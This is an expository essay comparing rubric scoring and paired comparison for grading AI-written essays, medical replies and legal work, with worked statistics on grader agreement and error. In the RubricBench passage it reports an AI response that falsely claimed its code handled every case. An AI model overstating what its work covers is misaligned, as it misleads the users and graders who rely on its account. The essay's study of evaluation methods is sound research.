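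Lay and expert readers judge AI writing very differently, so the choice of reader matters. Several literary scholars should rank the essays separately, because the rubric cannot be expected to agree with them more than they agree with one another. They should not include Penman, whose ideas of quality are already in the rubric. The sample also has to be large enough that a strong correlation is unlikely to arise by chance. With 20 essays, two unrelated rankings would have a correlation stronger than about 0.45, positive or negative, roughly one time in 20.

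Using another language model to do the ranking would be quicker, but it could make the results unreliable because such judges can favor AI writing. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked literature reviews by people above those by AI systems, but an automated judge gave the human reviews an Elo rating of 310 for overall usefulness and GPT-5.2's reviews 2,490. With a gap that large, the human reviews would almost never win a comparison. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar bias in judging stories. The automated judge gave every AI story a perfect score for originality, among other qualities, while the human raters were less impressed. Neither the judge nor the raters were told who wrote each story.

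Penman's grader may be less prone to this, because it answers 176 specific questions instead of giving an overall opinion. The judge in *LitReview Arena* was also more reliable on a more specific question. Its scores for whether a review included the important papers correlated moderately with the experts' (0.55). But a grader can answer each question correctly and still rank essays poorly if the questions give too much weight to the wrong things.

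*When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026) shows how this can happen. Three students of Korean language and literature scored 30 Korean essays on 16 criteria worth 100 points in total. Essays by language models averaged 71.8 points and those by school students 53.4. Nearly half of the difference came from spelling and appropriate formality, on which the models' essays almost always received full marks. The school students' essays had the highest or joint highest average on both creativity criteria, but the scorers agreed poorly about creativity. Only six essays were by school students, so the averages are uncertain, but they illustrate why Penman would need to look at the items behind any disagreement between the two rankings. If the scholars preferred an essay that scored badly, the items it failed would help show why.

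Readers can sometimes tell that a model wrote an essay even when the names are removed. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), five university admissions officers read 50 human and 50 AI-written application essays, though one finished only 60. Most could tell the two apart to some extent. Scholars ranking the Klara essays might also recognise AI prose and mark it down, so they should record their guesses about authorship along with their rankings. Researchers could then check whether scholars ranked an essay lower because they thought a model had written it.

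### Philosophers as judges

Human philosophers, including David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves, judge the essays in the AI Philosophy Competition, which also launched in 2026. Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley organised it, with funding from Forethought Research, to find out how good AI is at philosophy. Entrants could submit up to three original essays on any philosophical topic. AI had to write most of each essay, with some human guidance allowed, and entrants had to report how they produced it. The three main prizes total $6,000, and another $5,000 is for creative methods. Submissions closed on 31 October 2026, and the organisers plan to announce the results at the end of January 2027.

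Expert judges can reward an argument that nobody anticipated, which Penman's rubric cannot do. The limit of three essays also gives entrants less chance to get lucky or to learn what the judges like. The reports on methods should help show what guidance humans gave, whereas a rubric score alone doesn't show how an entrant worked.

The competition is less suitable for measuring whether guidance helps. Essays on different topics are hard to compare, and the rules do not provide for unguided essays as a baseline. Entrants can also be philosophers, in which case there may be no competence gap. Leiter Reports' *AI Philosophy Competition* (2026) adds that the panel leans towards technical areas of philosophy, where language models might be expected to do better. A strong result could therefore be weak evidence of how well AI handles the more interpretive parts of philosophy, which are closer to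 literary scholarship. One commenter on the announcement predicted that the winning methods would mostly patch weaknesses that AI companies will soon fix anyway. If so, those methods would not show that people can keep improving the work of stronger models.

Some philosophers think readers should care who wrote an essay even if the words would be the same. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) argues that an expert's having written something is itself evidence that the view is worth thinking about. Readers who cannot assess an argument themselves depend most on this evidence. If an AI wrote the essay, they have to get it elsewhere, such as from a journal's acceptance or a prize from expert judges.

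*Philosophy & Public Affairs*, a leading journal, knowingly published an article written mostly by Claude. The philosopher Simon Goldstein supplied the thesis, developed some of the arguments, corrected errors and approved the drafts. In *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, Goldstein says the two worked together "the way a heavy-handed supervisor writes with a PhD student". The article shows that a model can do most of the writing for publishable philosophy under an expert's direction. But Goldstein could recognise the model's errors, and Penman's contest is designed on the assumption that most entrants lack that skill.

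## Rubrics and paired comparisons

Penman's automated grader makes 176 separate decisions about an essay and adds up the points. The judges of the philosophy competition can instead read two essays and decide which is better. In comparative judgement, experts repeatedly choose the better of two pieces, and a statistical model turns their choices into a numerical scale.

### From overall marks to items

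An expert can mark an essay holistically, giving one mark for the whole. This lets the expert credit unexpected ideas, but other people cannot see how the expert arrived at the mark. An item-by-item rubric divides the expected work into criteria, each worth a number of points. Some marking schemes mix the two. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and language models grade legal answers, describes German schemes that set aside points for the grader's overall impression. Nobody else can check how the grader awarded those points, so Nagl would limit them to perhaps a tenth of the total and require a written reason.

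Many recent rubrics use yes-or-no items. Each item should cover only one thing, because an item such as "quotes the scene and explains its imagery" has no clear answer if the essay does just one of these. Graders agree more often on yes-or-no items than on finer scales, though Nagl points out that this is partly because yes-or-no items discard information.

*Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) scores some items with full points for meeting the item, half for partly meeting it, zero for an omission, and minus half for an error. One model's answer met one of seven equally weighted items, partly met three and omitted three, so it scored (1 + 3 × 0.5) / 7, or 35.7%. A yes-or-no rubric has no score for "partly met", so the same answer would get 14.3% if the grader counted those items as a no and 57.1% if the grader counted them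 as a yes.

The number of points for each item also affects what the total measures. Penman's items are worth one point each, so a theme with twenty items would count ten times as much as a theme with two. Surface features can take a large share of the total in the same way, as spelling and formality did in Park and Han's Korean essays. Nagl cites a proposal for German law exams that fixes the share for structure, style and language at 15–25% of the points.

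### Scoring a HealthBench answer

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, contains 5,000 conversations about health, and a model has to write the next reply in each. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote the rubrics, which have 48,562 items in total and a median of 11 per conversation. Each item is worth between −10 and +10 points. An automated grader decides, one item at a time, whether the item applies to the reply. The score is

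score = (sum of points for the items that apply) / (sum of all positive points available).

A negative item applies when the reply contains the fault it describes. It then lowers the score's numerator but never changes the denominator, so a reply can score below zero.

*OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) includes an example short enough to score by hand. A clinician writes that a patient with haemophilia, a disorder that stops blood from clotting properly, is bleeding into a joint. The clinician has already given the missing clotting factor, but the patient's blood pressure is still falling. An AI medical assistant recommends fluids and more clotting factor, but doesn't give a dose or say to call for help.

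| Item | Points | Applies? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to call for help within the first one or two sentences | +10 | No | 0 |
| Fails to say to call for emergency help | −10 | Yes | −10 |
| Mentions giving fluids | +7 | Yes | +7 |
| Recommends clotting factor with a specific dose | +8 | No | 0 |

The total is −3, and the positive points available are 10 + 7 + 8 = 25, so the reply scores −3/25 = −0.12. Leaving out the call for help lowers the total by twenty points, because the reply fails to earn ten and loses another ten. Together, the two items distinguish a late call for help from a missing one, though this looks like counting one mistake twice. With the rest of the reply unchanged, it would score 0.68 with the call for help at the start, 0.28 with the call further down, and −0.12 without it.

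The scores for individual replies still have to be combined into one score for the model. In Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a public version of the test, replies keep their negative scores, and the software limits only the final average to the range from 0 to 1. Ravichandran and colleagues describe limiting each reply's score instead, which would turn −0.12 into 0. If a second reply scored 0.60, the average would be 0.24 by the first method and 0.30 by the second. They work for the company that makes the assistant, and they report that it scored 0.68 on the 1,000 hardest conversations, compared with 0.46 for GPT-5. If they raised every negative score to zero and OpenAI did not, some of that lead comes from the difference in scoring method.

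Physicians who also wrote replies for HealthBench averaged 0.13 without AI, according to Inspect Evals, and 0.48 with access to models from April 2025, which scored 0.49 alone. The Decoder reported OpenAI's conclusion that its latest models outperform doctors on the test. But doctors rarely write long replies to chat messages, and 39% of the items concern completeness, so a good doctor's brief reply can easily score badly. The physicians' low average is therefore weak evidence that they know less medicine than the models. Length is a recognised problem with such tests, and *InclusionMed* (2026) notes that HealthBench Professional, a newer version for clinicians' questions, adjusts its scores for length.

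### Serious errors and unexpected answers

When a rubric adds up points, strengths can make up for faults, so its writer has to decide how many good points a dangerous mistake should cancel. In *NPCBench* (2026), a test of advice on a cancer of the upper throat, an answer can earn up to ten points. It loses two for each major error and one for each minor error, but its score cannot fall below zero. An answer with four points of good content therefore scores zero after two major errors, and further errors do not lower its score.

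A rubric may also miss an error that experts consider fatal. Nagl describes a study in which a language model graded three AI-written judgments from a Polish legal exam, using the official committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis. The model gave them 85 to 90 points out of 100, but the committee had failed all three for fundamental errors, with 8 to 37 points. One remedy is to make some requirements compulsory, so that points earned elsewhere can't make up for failing them. In PhysicianBench, which *InclusionMed* uses to test AI agents on electronic health records, a run succeeds only if it passes both the software checks and the rubric checks.

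Good answers that the rubric's author did not foresee are harder to score. Suppose a legal question is worth four points, and a "yes" leads to a second question worth six. Someone who gives a well-argued "no" never reaches the second question. If the examiner marks that answer out of ten, it can earn at most 40% although nothing in it is wrong, but if the examiner marks it out of four, it can earn 100% for much less work. Nagl concludes that the examiner has to write a separate path for such answers and decide what would count as an equal performance.

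### Borrowing an expert's standards

Someone with no medical training could apply most of the haemophilia rubric. They can check whether the first two sentences of a reply mention an emergency team even if they do not know why the patient needs one, because the physician who wrote the item has already decided that this matters. Other items still require expertise. A lay reader can see that a reply gives a dose but not whether the dose is safe, and cannot deduct points for invented medical facts without some way of checking them.

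In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how much it matters who writes a rubric's items. They selected 1,147 difficult pairs of AI responses from earlier datasets of human preferences, including many pairs in which the worse response was much longer, better formatted or more confident. For each request, two annotators separately wrote yes-or-no items without seeing the responses, and a senior reviewer merged them into a single rubric.

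Two people experienced in evaluating language models then judged 100 of the pairs. They picked the preferred response 92.0% of the time with the human-written rubrics, but 61.0% of the time with rubrics written by Google's Gemini model. Gemini itself scored 83.0% and 54.0% respectively on the same pairs. The two people therefore did much worse with Gemini's rubrics than Gemini did with the human-written ones, and not much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

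The larger tests used models as judges and had similar results. Across seven models, accuracy was 39–57% with no rubric, 47–60% when the model wrote its own, and 73–85% with the human-written rubric. Having the models write more items did not close the gap. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with two human-written items and 58.0% with a full rubric of its own.

One request helps explain the difference. A user asked for Java code to convert database queries from one language to another in "all the cases", which is not realistic. The human-written rubric required the response to admit this and say which cases it covered. The model-written rubric required particular programming tools and was written as if the impossible requirement could be met. It therefore favoured a response that falsely claimed to handle every case over one that was honest about its limits.

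Nobody judged the pairs without a rubric, so the human study doesn't show how much the good rubrics helped or whether the poor ones did harm. The two judges also had relevant experience, so we don't know how well a complete novice would do. Models released since then may write better rubrics, although the gap in these tests was nearly as large for Gemini 3 Pro (22 points) as for the much weaker GPT-4o-mini (27 points).

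The results still suggest that much of the expertise is in the rubric, which someone must be able to write. In one Chinese legal test that Nagl cites, this took about three expert hours per task. A model can write a draft, but Nagl argues that an examiner has to review it, because even a correct model answer does not settle which steps deserve points or which errors are worst. A programmer who knows too little about literature to grade an essay on *Klara and the Sun* could ask a model for a rubric, but would then have to judge the rubric with the same limited knowledge.

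### Turning choices into a scale

Experts who cannot write down everything they look for may still be able to tell which of two essays is better. In 1927, the psychologist L. L. Thurstone showed how to build a scale from such choices. He assumed that a person's impression of the same thing varies from one occasion to the next, so the lighter of two weights will sometimes feel heavier. This happens more often when the weights are similar, so the share of people who choose each one indicates how much they differ. The same reasoning applies to qualities that no instrument can measure, such as the strength of an opinion or the quality of an essay.

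Most researchers now use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If essays A and B have positions a and b on the scale, the probability that a judge prefers A is

P(A over B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)).

When A is one unit above B, this is 1 / (1 + 0.368) = 0.73, so judges should prefer A 73% of the time. In practice, researchers observe the choices and estimate the positions from them. If judges chose A in 73 of 100 comparisons, the estimated difference is ln(73/27), or about 1. Elo ratings use the same formula with smaller units, and one unit here is about 174 Elo points.

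If B is also one unit above a third essay, C, then A is two units above C, and the formula predicts that judges would prefer A to C 88% of the time, even if nobody has compared them. This saves a lot of work, since 200 essays form 19,900 pairs. But the formula assumes that a single scale can describe all the choices. If judges prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of positions on the scale fits these choices. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) cites evidence that language models acting as judges have circular preferences like this.

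The formula uses only the difference between two positions, so adding ten to every position would change nothing. The scale therefore has no natural zero or pass mark. The top essay may be excellent or just the best of a poor set.

### The attorneys' comparisons

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had practising attorneys use both methods to judge work on the same 30 legal tasks, such as drafting a client email or analysing a court filing. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote versions of each piece of work, with instructions to make its depth, precision, judgement and three other qualities "excellent", "good" or "intermediate". For each task, an attorney either scored three versions with a rubric written by legal experts or compared the same three versions in pairs. The 51 attorneys had a median of ten years' experience and made about 1,500 judgements with each method.

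| Result | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Individual judgements that favoured the higher level | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Tasks with "excellent" above "intermediate" after pooling | 97% | 57% |
| Median time per judgement | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

A rank correlation of 1 means the order was exactly as intended, and a random order would average 0. The comparisons therefore recovered the intended order almost perfectly, while the rubrics barely did. Each comparison took less than half as long as a rubric score. The language models that Yang and colleagues used as graders also did better with comparisons in all eight cases.

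The gap between 0.908 and 0.150 is much larger than the gap in accuracy between individual judgements. With only three levels, the rank correlation for a task can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1 unless there are ties, so one reversal changes it greatly. Pooling also magnifies small differences. Each pair of levels in a task received about 17 comparisons. If each judgement is independently right 66.9% of the time, the majority of 17 will be right 93% of the time. At 54.2%, the majority will be right only 64% of the time, so a gap of 13 points becomes one of 29. One attorney choosing between two drafts would still pick the one intended to be better only about two times in three.

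The time saving also depends on the number of pieces. Three pieces form three pairs, so each attorney made as many comparisons as they would have made rubric scores. Twenty pieces form 190 pairs. At these speeds, comparing every pair would take about six hours, while scoring all twenty pieces with a rubric would take about an hour and a half. Researchers can leave out many of the pairs, but comparisons take less time in total only if each piece appears in fewer than about five pairs.

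Length may explain much of the attorneys' success. The higher-level version was the longer one in 99.3% of pairs. Yang and colleagues therefore regenerated the lower-level versions to make them longer than the excellent ones, and twelve of the attorneys judged 300 of the new pairs. They chose the excellent version 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3%. If being longer helps a version as much as being shorter hurts it, the attorneys would have chosen the excellent version 57% of the time had the two versions been equally long. That is close to the 54.2% for rubrics, though the figures come from different sets of pairs. The attorneys were not necessarily wrong to prefer the longer versions, because longer legal work may be better and the replacements may have gained useful content.

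The three levels may also not match actual differences in legal quality. They are the levels Yang and colleagues asked Claude to write at, and Claude may sometimes have written a better memo when asked for one that was only good. Attorneys with at least 20 years' experience chose the higher level only 56% of the time, compared with 75% for those with three years or less, although the most experienced might be expected to recognise real differences best. These groups had only seven and three members, but the figures for attorneys in between also tended to fall with experience.

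The rubrics also had weaknesses. Versions from different quality levels received the same number of points on a single rubric item in about three-quarters of comparisons. When GPT-5.4 did the scoring, positive points rose from 9.4 to 9.9 to 10.3 as the intended quality increased, but deductions rose from 1.9 to 2.3 to 3.0, so the totals were almost the same at 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3. Without the deductions, GPT-5.4 would have scored the "excellent" version above the "intermediate" one in 83% of tasks instead of 37%. Longer work has more room for mistakes, so the deductions may have hidden real improvements, or they may have reflected errors that the attorneys missed when comparing versions. Removing deductions made little difference to the attorneys' own rubric scores.

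*JudgmentBench* is therefore good evidence that comparisons can detect differences that a particular rubric misses, but weaker evidence that they measure legal quality better in general. Nagl points out that real answers often differ in which issues they cover, and a rubric is well suited to recording those differences. On four American law-school exams, an automated grader that used the professor's rubric to compare answers in pairs did no better than one that simply applied the rubric.

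### Reasons to keep a rubric

A rubric shows students which items their essay failed, so they know what to improve and can challenge a particular decision. Paired comparisons give them only a rank, such as 40th out of 200. German examination law entitles candidates to the main reasons for their grade, and Nagl argues that a bare preference cannot provide them.

Other people can also check the standard itself. *Position* (2026), a paper on medical AI, compares the 1,135 items in HealthBench Professional with clinical guidelines. The guidelines supported 881 of the 985 clinical items and contradicted 28. These counts are approximate because a language model did much of the matching, with manual checks. Even so, the comparison identifies specific items that physicians can correct. A similar fault in comparative judgement, such as a shared preference for long answers, is harder to find because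 nobody wrote it down.

A rubric can also be reused. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied 41,180 HealthBench items to the summaries Google generates above its search results, without needing new judgements from physicians. A comparative scale needs new judgements for each piece of work added to it.

Being able to reuse a rubric matters most when there is a competence gap. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that lay readers often disagree with experts about which piece is better, so comparative judgement needs competent judges for every comparison. A rubric needs experts mainly to write and test it, after which people with less knowledge can apply at least the items that don't require further judgement.

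The two methods can also work together. Literary scholars could rank a sample of the Klara essays blind by comparing them in pairs, and Penman could use any disagreements between the ranking and the scores to improve the rubric.

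## Consistent grading and correct grading

Researchers can easily test the reliability of Penman's 176-item score by grading the same essays again. To test its validity, they need someone who can tell good work from bad, and few people can do that where there is a competence gap.

### Four measures of agreement

The percentage of decisions on which two graders agree is easy to understand but misleading when few essays meet the item being graded.

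| | Second grader: yes | Second grader: no |
|---|---|---|
| First grader: yes | 2 | 4 |
| First grader: no | 4 | 90 |

They agree on 92 essays. But each says yes to only six, so they would agree on most essays even if each handed out six yeses at random. Both would then say yes with probability 0.06² = 0.0036 and no with probability 0.94² = 0.8836, which makes 88.7% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa (κ) measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the graders cover:

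κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887) = 0.29.

If the item had been common, with both graders saying yes to 46 essays and no to another 46, the same 92% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.84. The low kappa for the rare item reflects a real problem, because when one grader awards the point, the other awards it only one time in three. Rare items matter a lot in Penman's contest because the case for the entrants depends on 46 items that the baseline essays never met.

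Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement alike, which makes little sense for marks on a scale. Weighted kappa counts larger disagreements more heavily:

weighted κ = 1 − (weighted disagreement observed) / (weighted disagreement expected by chance).

The usual version squares the distance between the marks, so a disagreement between a 1 and a 5 counts sixteen times as much as one between a 3 and a 4.

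Krippendorff's alpha (α) has the same form but works with any number of graders, with missing marks and with several kinds of scale. Its expected disagreement comes from pooling all the marks and pairing them at random. The two graders above disagreed on 8% of essays. Random pairs drawn from their 200 marks, 12 of them yeses, would disagree 11.3% of the time, so α = 1 − 0.08/0.113 = 0.29.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is for numerical marks such as percentages. It is the share of the variation in marks that comes from differences between the essays:

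ICC = essay variance / (essay variance + marker variance + remaining variance).

Marker variance comes from some markers being harsher than others, and the remaining variance covers everything else, such as one marker's dislike of a particular essay. If the essay, marker and remaining variances are 60, 10 and 30, the ICC is 60/100, or 0.6. Some versions of the ICC leave out marker variance, so a harsh marker and a lenient one who rank the essays identically count as agreeing.

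All four statistics use only the graders' marks, so they would come out the same if every mark were wrong in the same way.

### How errors add up over 176 items

Suppose a grader gets each of the 176 decisions wrong 5% of the time, at random. The total then has a standard deviation of

√(176 × 0.05 × 0.95) = 2.9 points.

The errors also shift the average. An essay that truly meets 60 items loses 60 × 0.05 = 3 points that it deserved, and gains 116 × 0.05 = 5.8 points that it did not, so its score is 2.8 points too high on average. For an essay that truly meets T items, the average score is

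T + 0.05 × (176 − 2T).

Essays that meet fewer than 88 items therefore gain points and those that meet more lose them, so a true difference of ten points shrinks to nine. Averaging the totals of many gradings removes the scatter but leaves this shift. A majority vote on each item removes both, provided the errors are random. With five runs, the chance that at least three are wrong about an item falls to about 0.1%.

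Small differences between essays are hard to detect with this much noise. An essay that truly meets three more items than another would get the higher score only about 70% of the time.

The calculation also assumes that errors on different items are independent. But a grader that forms a good general impression of an essay may give it the benefit of the doubt on many items. A correlation of just 0.02 between errors on different items would more than double the standard deviation, to 6.1 points.

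Five per cent is only an illustration. The contest's interim figures do not fit a rate of wrong passes that high, but they would not show items that were wrongly failed.

### Reducing the noise

Graders have less to disagree about when an item checks a single fact. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) tested graders on items of this kind. The benchmark has AI agents answer questions about software, write tests and reorganise code. Software engineers wrote the items so that each could be checked on its own with a yes or no. Three other experts then reviewed them, and the researchers dropped any item that at least two of the three considered invalid, ambiguous or too prescriptive.

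Claude Opus 4.5 then graded the same 30 answers five times and gave the same verdict each time on 99.2% of 510 items. Agreement between different models was lower, with kappas of 0.74 to 0.84, and the kappa between Claude and human graders was 0.88. Raghavendra and colleagues credit the design of the items, though they did not test a looser rubric for comparison. It also helps that the items concern code, because it is easier to judge whether an answer shows that a database allows duplicate addresses than whether an essay explains the effect of Klara's narration.

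Claude's verdicts differed between repeated runs on only about four of the 510 items, which a random slip rate of less than 0.2% per decision would explain. Its kappa of 0.88 with people means they disagreed on about 6% of items, if yes and no are equally common. Grading the answers more times would remove almost none of that disagreement.

Repeated runs matter more when a single item can decide the result. In SWE Atlas, an answer must pass every compulsory item, and questions about code have 10.5 items on average. With ten items, a grader that had a 5% chance of wrongly failing each one would pass a flawless answer about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰).

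In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write follow-ups to scientific papers and graded the results against strict rubrics. Two graders each assessed 52 of the follow-up papers four times. Claude Opus 5.5 was more consistent on individual items, giving 93–95% of them the same rating in all four runs, compared with 88–90% for GPT-6 Astra. But it gave only 58% of papers the same overall grade in all four runs, compared with 87% for GPT-6 Astra. Claude's item ratings changed less often, but the changes seem to have fallen more often on items that decided the overall grade. Researchers who report only item-level consistency could therefore pick the grader with less stable overall grades.

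Anchor examples are marked pieces of work that show a grader what each level looks like. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) measured how anchor examples, and grading each criterion in a separate call to the model, affected the marking of school essays. It used Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two graders put every pair of essays in the same order and −1 if they put every pair in the opposite order.

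GPT-4o originally graded all the criteria in one call, without examples. Its agreement with people rose on every criterion tested when the researchers gave it three marked essays and some extra context, and used a separate call for each criterion. Agreement rose from 0.439 to 0.554 for word choice in one set of essays, but only from 0.696 to 0.698 for content in another. Llama 3.1 benefited mainly from the separate calls, and the examples and context made it worse on several criteria.

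Separate calls had the largest effect in another test, where the models answered yes-or-no questions about whether a response had followed its instructions. When GPT-4o answered all the questions together, it said yes too readily, and its agreement with people was 0.167. Asking each question separately raised this to 0.464. When the questions were asked together, a general impression seems to have spread from one answer to the next, which is also what makes totals so unstable. On essays, however, separate calls sometimes lowered GPT-4o's agreement with people. Both models are old, so the direction of these effects is a better guide than their size.

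*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), from the American research organisation RAND, seems to support the opposite conclusion. It compared five grading methods, using five language models and four sets of work that experts had already graded. The simplest method, giving the model a single rubric, did best and reduced the average error by 9 to 25 percentage points. Breaking the task into separate criteria consistently did worse than simpler methods, and automatically optimising the instructions often added noise. In several cases the simplest method was at least as accurate as non-expert human graders, at less than a thousandth of the cost.

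The two results conflict less than they appear to. Huynh and colleagues also found that replacing one overall judgement with several smaller ones did not reliably improve agreement with people. Separate calls helped mostly when the task was already divided into parts. Penman's rubric is divided into 176 items by design, so the remaining choice is how many to grade in each call. Dev and colleagues found that going through a list of items gave no consistent advantage overall, though it may help smaller models or graders with long lists of criteria. Grading 200 submissions one item at a time takes about 35,000 calls, so it would be sensible to compare one item per call with several per call on a few essays that a scholar has marked by hand.

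### When human markers disagree

Human markers sometimes disagree too much to provide a standard for automated graders. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme example. Five markers with experience of a physics course at Durham University read 60 scripts, each containing five short essays on topics such as the debate between Thomas Kuhn and Karl Popper. The markers did not know which scripts were by people and which were by AI. The intraclass correlation between their marks was 0.035, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.11.

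In other words, about 3.5% of the variation in marks came from differences between the scripts. The markers agreed about the usual level, since any two of them differed by an average of only seven marks out of 100, but had almost no shared view of which scripts were better. Averaging more markers helps slowly. The reliability of an average of k markers is

k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC),

which comes to 0.15 for these five. Reaching 0.8 would take about 110 markers.

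This is not typical of all marking. Earlier studies of British psychology degrees found correlations between first and second markers ranging from 0.47 to 0.93. The ICC also depends on how much the work varies in quality, so even careful markers will get a low ICC if all the scripts are about equally good. Penman's scholars could have the same problem if the best essays in the contest are similarly good.

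Yeadon and colleagues then had five language models mark 55 of the scripts. With no guidance, the average of the models' marks differed from the average human mark by 13.4 points. Giving the models the course's marking guidance barely reduced the error. Adding the other five scripts and their marks as anchor examples cut it to 3.2 points, less than the typical difference between two human markers. But the models still failed to rank the scripts as the human markers did, with a correlation of 0.03.

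The models had learned from the examples what marks people usually give. Most human marks were close to 66, and averaging five markers' scores for each script brings the marks closer together. By a rough calculation from the published spread, someone who gave every script 66 without reading it would have missed the human average by only about 2.3 points, a smaller error than the models made. A low average error is therefore poor evidence of good marking when most of the work gets similar marks.

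The near-zero correlation is, in turn, only weak evidence against the models. The human average has a reliability of 0.15, so even a grader that measured the scripts' true quality perfectly could correlate with it at only about √0.15 = 0.39. A good but imperfect grader might reach 0.24, which a sample of 55 scripts cannot reliably distinguish from zero. The same models ranked answers to structured physics questions much as people did, with correlations above 0.6, and they did better still on scientific plots. Yeadon and colleagues accept that unreliable human marks limit what anyone can conclude about the models.

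### More agreement, no more accuracy

When graders disagree about an item, its wording may be unclear. An obvious remedy is to rewrite the items that cause the most disagreement. This doesn't require an expert, so it appeals to overseers who are less competent than the AI at the task.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested the remedy with five graders: three Claude models, one from OpenAI and one from Google. They split each rubric into clauses, had the graders apply every clause to a sample of work, and picked out the clauses with the most disagreement. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote those clauses, using the cases the graders had disagreed on and the reasons they had given. Where possible, it also attached examples that all five graders had passed or failed. As a control, it rewrote an equal number of other clauses in the same way. Han and Kim used human ratings only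 at the end, to check the results.

The clearest results came from 400 summaries of news articles, which three experts had rated for qualities such as coherence and relevance.

| Rubric for news summaries | Agreement among graders (α) | Agreement with experts (τ) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.577 | 0.501 |
| Disputed clauses rewritten | 0.646 | 0.494 |
| Other clauses rewritten | 0.572 | 0.516 |

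Rewriting the disputed clauses raised agreement among the graders by 0.069 (95% confidence interval 0.046 to 0.092). Rewriting other clauses did not, so the improvement came from targeting the disputed clauses and not just from adding words and examples. Agreement with the experts changed by −0.007 (95% confidence interval −0.037 to 0.021). This interval allows for a small gain or a somewhat larger loss, but not for a gain as large as the one in agreement among the graders.

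Suppose, for example, that graders must judge whether an essay "engages with Klara's narration". Some pass any essay that mentions that Klara tells the story, while others want an account of how her point of view limits what the reader learns. The scholar who wrote this rubric item meant the second. An editor who sees only the disagreement might rewrite the item as "states that Klara is the narrator". Every grader can now apply it, but they will all pass essays that the scholar would have failed, including ones that some graders correctly failed before the change.

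Han and Kim similarly explain that disagreement shows where a clause has several readings but not which one the experts intended. They suggest using disagreement to find the unclear clauses, then settling their meaning with a small set of human marks or the original instructions. For Penman's rubric this would be quick, because Penman wrote every item and can say what it means.

The procedure had no clear effect on the other two datasets. On medical conversations from HealthBench, the rewritten clauses applied to only 15% of the cases, which left little room for improvement. On chatbot dialogues, agreement among the graders rose by 0.027, less than the 0.05 threshold the researchers had set in advance for an effect. The main finding therefore comes from one dataset. Three of the five graders also came from the same model family as the editor, so its wording may have been unusually easy for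 them to agree on.

### How graders come to share an error

Many projects average the marks from a panel of models, in the hope that one model's mistakes will cancel another's. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues tested this in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026). They had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash re-mark 761 psychology assignments that staff at three British universities had already marked.

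Each model marked the same 165 assignments five times and was extremely consistent, with an intraclass correlation between runs of at least 0.97. But all three pulled their marks towards about 61. Assignments that staff had marked below 50 received 11.6 points too many on average, and first-class assignments (70 or more) received 11.9 too few. Explicitly telling the models to avoid bunching marks in the middle did not make any of them more accurate.

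All three models erred in the same direction on 63.4% of assignments, compared with the 18.8% that Corsi and colleagues would have expected if the errors were independent. Averaging therefore achieved little, and at no university was the panel reliably better than its best member. If each model's errors have the same standard deviation, and any two models' errors have a correlation of r, the error of an average of n models is

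√(r + (1 − r)/n)

times that of a single model. For three independent models this is 0.58, a reduction of 42%. Among assignments with the same human mark, the correlation between the models' errors was about 0.75. At that level three models reduce the error by only 9%, and a panel of any size could not reduce it by more than 13%.

Agreement within the panel did not indicate accuracy either. The models agreed with each other most at Manchester Metropolitan University, where their marks were furthest from those of the staff.

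This analysis treats the staff's marks as correct, which exaggerates the models' shared error. If a tired marker gives a good assignment 55 and three models give it 65, all three count as wrong in the same direction. Some of the correlation must come from cases like this, since human markers differ so much. Such cases are unlikely to explain all of it, because the models' marks also depended more on surface features. The models' average mark was related to 20 of 33 measures such as vocabulary, sentence structure and length, while the staff's marks were related to five. Averaging makes such relations easier to detect, so the difference is somewhat overstated.

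Models can also share an error because a wrong answer looks right. Yeadon and colleagues found 13 physics questions on which all five models gave full marks to an answer that people had given zero. One question asked for the total force on the bottom of a swimming pool. The answer was neatly set out, with sensible units, but counted only the weight of the water and left out the much larger force from the air above it. When the researchers supplied the correct solutions, only two such cases remained. But the number of answers that people had accepted and all five models rejected rose from nine to twelve. The models were sometimes too strict about rounding or wording, and having the correct solutions seems to have made this worse.

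A mistake in the marking guide can mislead a whole panel. Yeadon and colleagues gave the models deliberately false solutions, such as ones with the sign reversed or the main number doubled. The panel's average error rose from 13% of the available marks with no solution to 32% with a false one. Five correct answers to longer questions received zero from every model because the guide they shared was wrong. If one of Penman's 176 items misdescribes the novel, all the graders will reward the same mistake, and no statistic based on their agreement will reveal it.

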